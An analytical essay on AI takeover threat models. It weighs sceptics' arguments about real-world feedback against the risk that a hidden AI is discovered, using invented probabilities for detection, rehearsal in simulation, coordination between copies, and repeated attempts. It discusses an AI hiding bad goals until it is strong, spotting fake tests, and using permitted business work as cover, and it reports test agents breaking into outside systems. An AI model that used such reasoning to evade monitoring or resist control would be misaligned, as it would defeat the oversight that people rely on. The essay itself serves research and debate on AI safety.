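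Intelligence can also reduce waiting in ways the table leaves out. An AI that diagnoses problems better may need 10 corrections instead of 20, which would cut the shop's total to about 60 days. It could open four shops and test four changes in the same week, if no test depended on another's result. An AI that wanted power and could think very fast would choose its methods to avoid slow trades like retail and do as much as possible in software.

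Cotra also objects that careful hospitals, courts and companies may take decades to adopt AI, but a disaster needs only one place where things move quickly. She expects harmful uses to advance faster than helpful ones because regulations and customers' preferences don't hold them back. This is a good answer to the claim that AI's effects will be slow everywhere. But harmful uses still have to wait for feedback, because a criminal also has to find out whether a scheme has worked.

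*ai is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, agrees that AI spreads slowly where safety is critical and that what AI can do differs from what it does reliably, but argues that they understate how much AI will eventually change. Even if they do, that may not make a takeover easier, because a slow transformation leaves people time to respond.

The dispute is partly about where the important progress happens. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor's view that progress comes from using AI in the real world with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Much of that work is programming, where results come quickly, although training a large model still takes weeks.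 The two maintain that even a self-improved AI would run into the same outside limits when people tried to use it.

### What a visible mistake costs

Luna could order too many candles in full view of everyone and carry on the next day, but a mistake by an AI secretly trying to take power could expose it and end the attempt.

Suppose a dangerous AI makes 20 corrections to its plan, and each has an independent 5% chance of leading people to discover what it is doing. The chance that it stays undiscovered is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. By the fourteenth correction, discovery is more likely than not. Adapting helps the AI fix its plan, but every correction adds to the risk of discovery. More novel tasks need more corrections, so they are harder to keep secret.

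The result depends heavily on the 5% chance of detection per correction, which is an invented figure. At 1%, the AI stays hidden 82% of the time. If the chance starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point with each correction as people grow more suspicious, the AI stays hidden only 4% of the time.

The chances of discovery may also not be independent from one correction to the next. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that somebody is watching closely. If so, each correction carries a 20% risk of discovery, and otherwise there is no risk. The average is still 5% per correction, but the AI now stays hidden about 75% of the time, because usually nobody is watching. Monitoring every system moderately well could therefore catch more than monitoring a few very well and the rest not at all.

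Discovering a dangerous AI also doesn't guarantee that people will stop it. They have to understand what they have found, agree on what to do and still be able to do it. The crew at Mann Gulch saw many signs that their fire was not routine but kept explaining them away.

AI could make both hiding and searching easier. Narayanan would like researchers to measure which side gains more by repeatedly setting automated attackers against automated defenders as the technology improves. He mentions the Cyber Grand Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which programs had to defend complex systems within seconds. As far as he knows, nobody repeated it after 2016. Without such measurements, a sceptic who assumes a 5% risk and a pessimist who assumes 1% are both guessing.

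### Rehearsals, copies and permitted work

An AI could reduce the number of risky corrections by rehearsing in a simulation, where failures are quick and nobody sees them. If it could make half of its 20 corrections there, its chance of staying hidden would rise from 36% to 60%.

Rehearsal helps most with the technical parts of a plan and least with the parts that depend on opponents, because it is only as good as the simulation. The agents that learned unfamiliar games by writing a program to predict the next move could check that program against a game with fixed rules. A simulation of a government would have to predict how officials respond to something they have never seen, and an AI that could predict that reliably would hardly need to rehearse. Even a technical rehearsal can miss something, as the water-tank rehearsal for Skylab did when it left out the cable connectors.

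The AI may also carry over general skills from easier tasks. Cotra imagines that ten million practice runs in video games could cut the number of real examples needed to learn a profession from ten million to ten thousand. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog makes a similar point, that people learn to drive quickly because they already know a lot about the world. The reader suggests that someone learning a thousandth task gets a great deal of help from the previous 999.

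Narayanan says he would be impressed by an AI that learned a real-world skill, such as planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, almost entirely in a laboratory. He accepts that this would count against his argument. The evidence so far is mixed. The best agents now learn new games in about as few moves as people do, but when Singh and colleagues trained small models on altered tasks, the practice carried over only weakly to a different collection of tasks.

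Many copies of an AI can gather feedback in many places at once, and because they share the same training, each can guess what the others will do without long instructions, as well-trained officers can. But one copy's discovery can expose the others. Suppose five copies each make 20 corrections, with the same 5% risk of discovery per correction as before. If discovering one copy leads people to all the others, the chance that the whole group stays hidden is less than 1%. If it reveals nothing about the rest, there is an 89% chance that at least one stays hidden. Copies also tend to misjudge situations in the same way.

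Permitted work seems to me a bigger problem for the sceptics than either of these.

An AI that openly runs a business doesn't have to hide its activity, and its mistakes look like ordinary ones. Luna lost tens of thousands of dollars, and Andon Labs let it carry on. An AI that ran thousands of shops, laboratories and offices could learn from all of them how to hire people, move money and deal with officials, while the owners bore the losses from its mistakes. The owners could read the records of what it did, and it would get no practice at things they forbid, such as resisting shutdown. But it would learn most of what it needed to know about the world from feedback on legitimate work, without hurry and at little risk.

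### Do agents still lack what adapting takes?

Claims about what AI agents lack can go out of date within months. In 2026, the best agents went from scoring almost nothing on the ARC-AGI-3 games to scoring high within six months. The evidence for the sceptics' premise now comes mainly from long projects in which agents deal with people, such as Andon Labs' shop and café.

Cotra suggested in 2025 that the abilities in which AI still fell short of people were noticing its own errors and learning from little data. She thought that if these improved, agents might become reliable without long practice in each trade. Narayanan agreed that this was possible but thought slower progress more likely. The sceptics' argument relies on the same weaknesses, so it would lose much of its force if Cotra turned out to be right.

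Companies also have commercial reasons to remove those weaknesses. A shopkeeper wants an agent that finds another supplier when the usual one closes, and an agent that can do this has some of the skills a takeover would require. Grace describes AI systems that instead follow something like a large set of reflexes. Such a system might tidy a house or run a social media account very well without looking for strange new ways to reach its goal. Grace thinks many customers would prefer this, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. But such a system would cope badly with change, which gives its maker a reason to build a more flexible one.

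An AI would also need people's cooperation, at least until machines could do all the physical work. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not become meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They say the same about forecasting political events, where they think teams of experts with simple tools can already get close to the best possible accuracy. Scott Alexander, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, replied that there was no evolutionary pressure for people to become nearly perfect forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends more on tools and training, which keep improving, than on biology.

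Even if the prediction about persuasion is right, it gives limited protection. Luna paid its painters, so it did not have to persuade them to act against their interests. An AI with money could get a lot of help from people who didn't know what they were contributing to.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents being tested had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations. These break-ins fell far short of taking power, and people did find out about them, but they weaken the argument that agents are harmless because they can't act effectively outside a test.

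### From one failure to many attempts

Suppose the sceptics are right that any single attempt would probably fail. If there are 50 independent attempts over the years and each has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. A low chance of success per attempt is reassuring only if there are few attempts, or if people learn from each one.

If each failed attempt teaches people enough to cut the next one's chance of success by a tenth, the overall chance falls from 64% to about 18%. These numbers are invented, like the others, but they show that the sceptics' conclusion depends on how people respond to failed attempts as well as on how good the AI is. To stay safe, people have to recognise each attempt, find out how it happened and fix the weakness before the next one, which takes the same capacities the AI needs to succeed.

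### When people get only one chance

People who fear a takeover can reply that the sceptics' argument also applies to keeping AI safe. Nobody has ever controlled an AI more capable than all of humanity, so people would have to do it by adapting, and adapting requires survivable mistakes. If the first serious failure put the AI permanently beyond human control, people would have no chance to use what they learned from it.

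In the earlier example of a plan with ten uncertain steps, losing the ability to repair failures cut the chance of success from 54% to 11%. The chance would fall by the same amount for a safety plan of that kind.

People could compensate by finding wrong assumptions in advance with weaker AI that can't do irreversible harm. If they found only 30% of the wrong assumptions this way, their chance of success would be about 22%, and if they found 90%, it would be about 82%. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much people can learn from weak systems that will still be true of powerful ones.

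Narayanan is optimistic because he thinks AI progress will be continuous enough for society to meet small versions of each problem first and build up something like an immune system. He argues that some safety measures make the world more fragile, because they prevent every small failure until a large one happens. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control an AI without perfecting its goals, and that such control doesn't seem particularly hard to achieve.

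The main reason for pessimism is that an AI's behaviour may depend on whether it could succeed. A system with bad goals that knows it is too weak to win has a reason to behave well, so years of good behaviour might be weak evidence of what it would do with more power. Testers can offer it a fake opportunity, but a capable system may recognise the fake, and they can't safely offer it a real one. Skylab's engineers had a milder version of this problem. They had assumed the heat shield would fit tightly against the hull, and the launch proved them wrong. They could still save the station because the failure left it in orbit with a working airlock.

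Lessons from weak systems may still carry over to stronger ones, as many do in engineering, and weaker AI could help people with the research. The newness of the situation doesn't settle the matter, because it is equally new to the AI and to the people trying to control it. The advantage lies with whoever can fail and try again. At present that is mostly people, who can usually switch off an agent, study its records and train it differently. The advantage would pass to the AI if copies of it were running where nobody could reach them, or if people depended on it too much to switch it off.

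Cotra particularly worries that companies will use their best systems mainly to speed up their own AI research, so the rest of the world will see few small failures before a large one. She proposes watching how much authority companies give AI internally, such as over purchasing, large sums of money or teams of staff. Narayanan told her that evidence of rapid growth in such authority would substantially change his views, and he supports requiring companies to disclose it.
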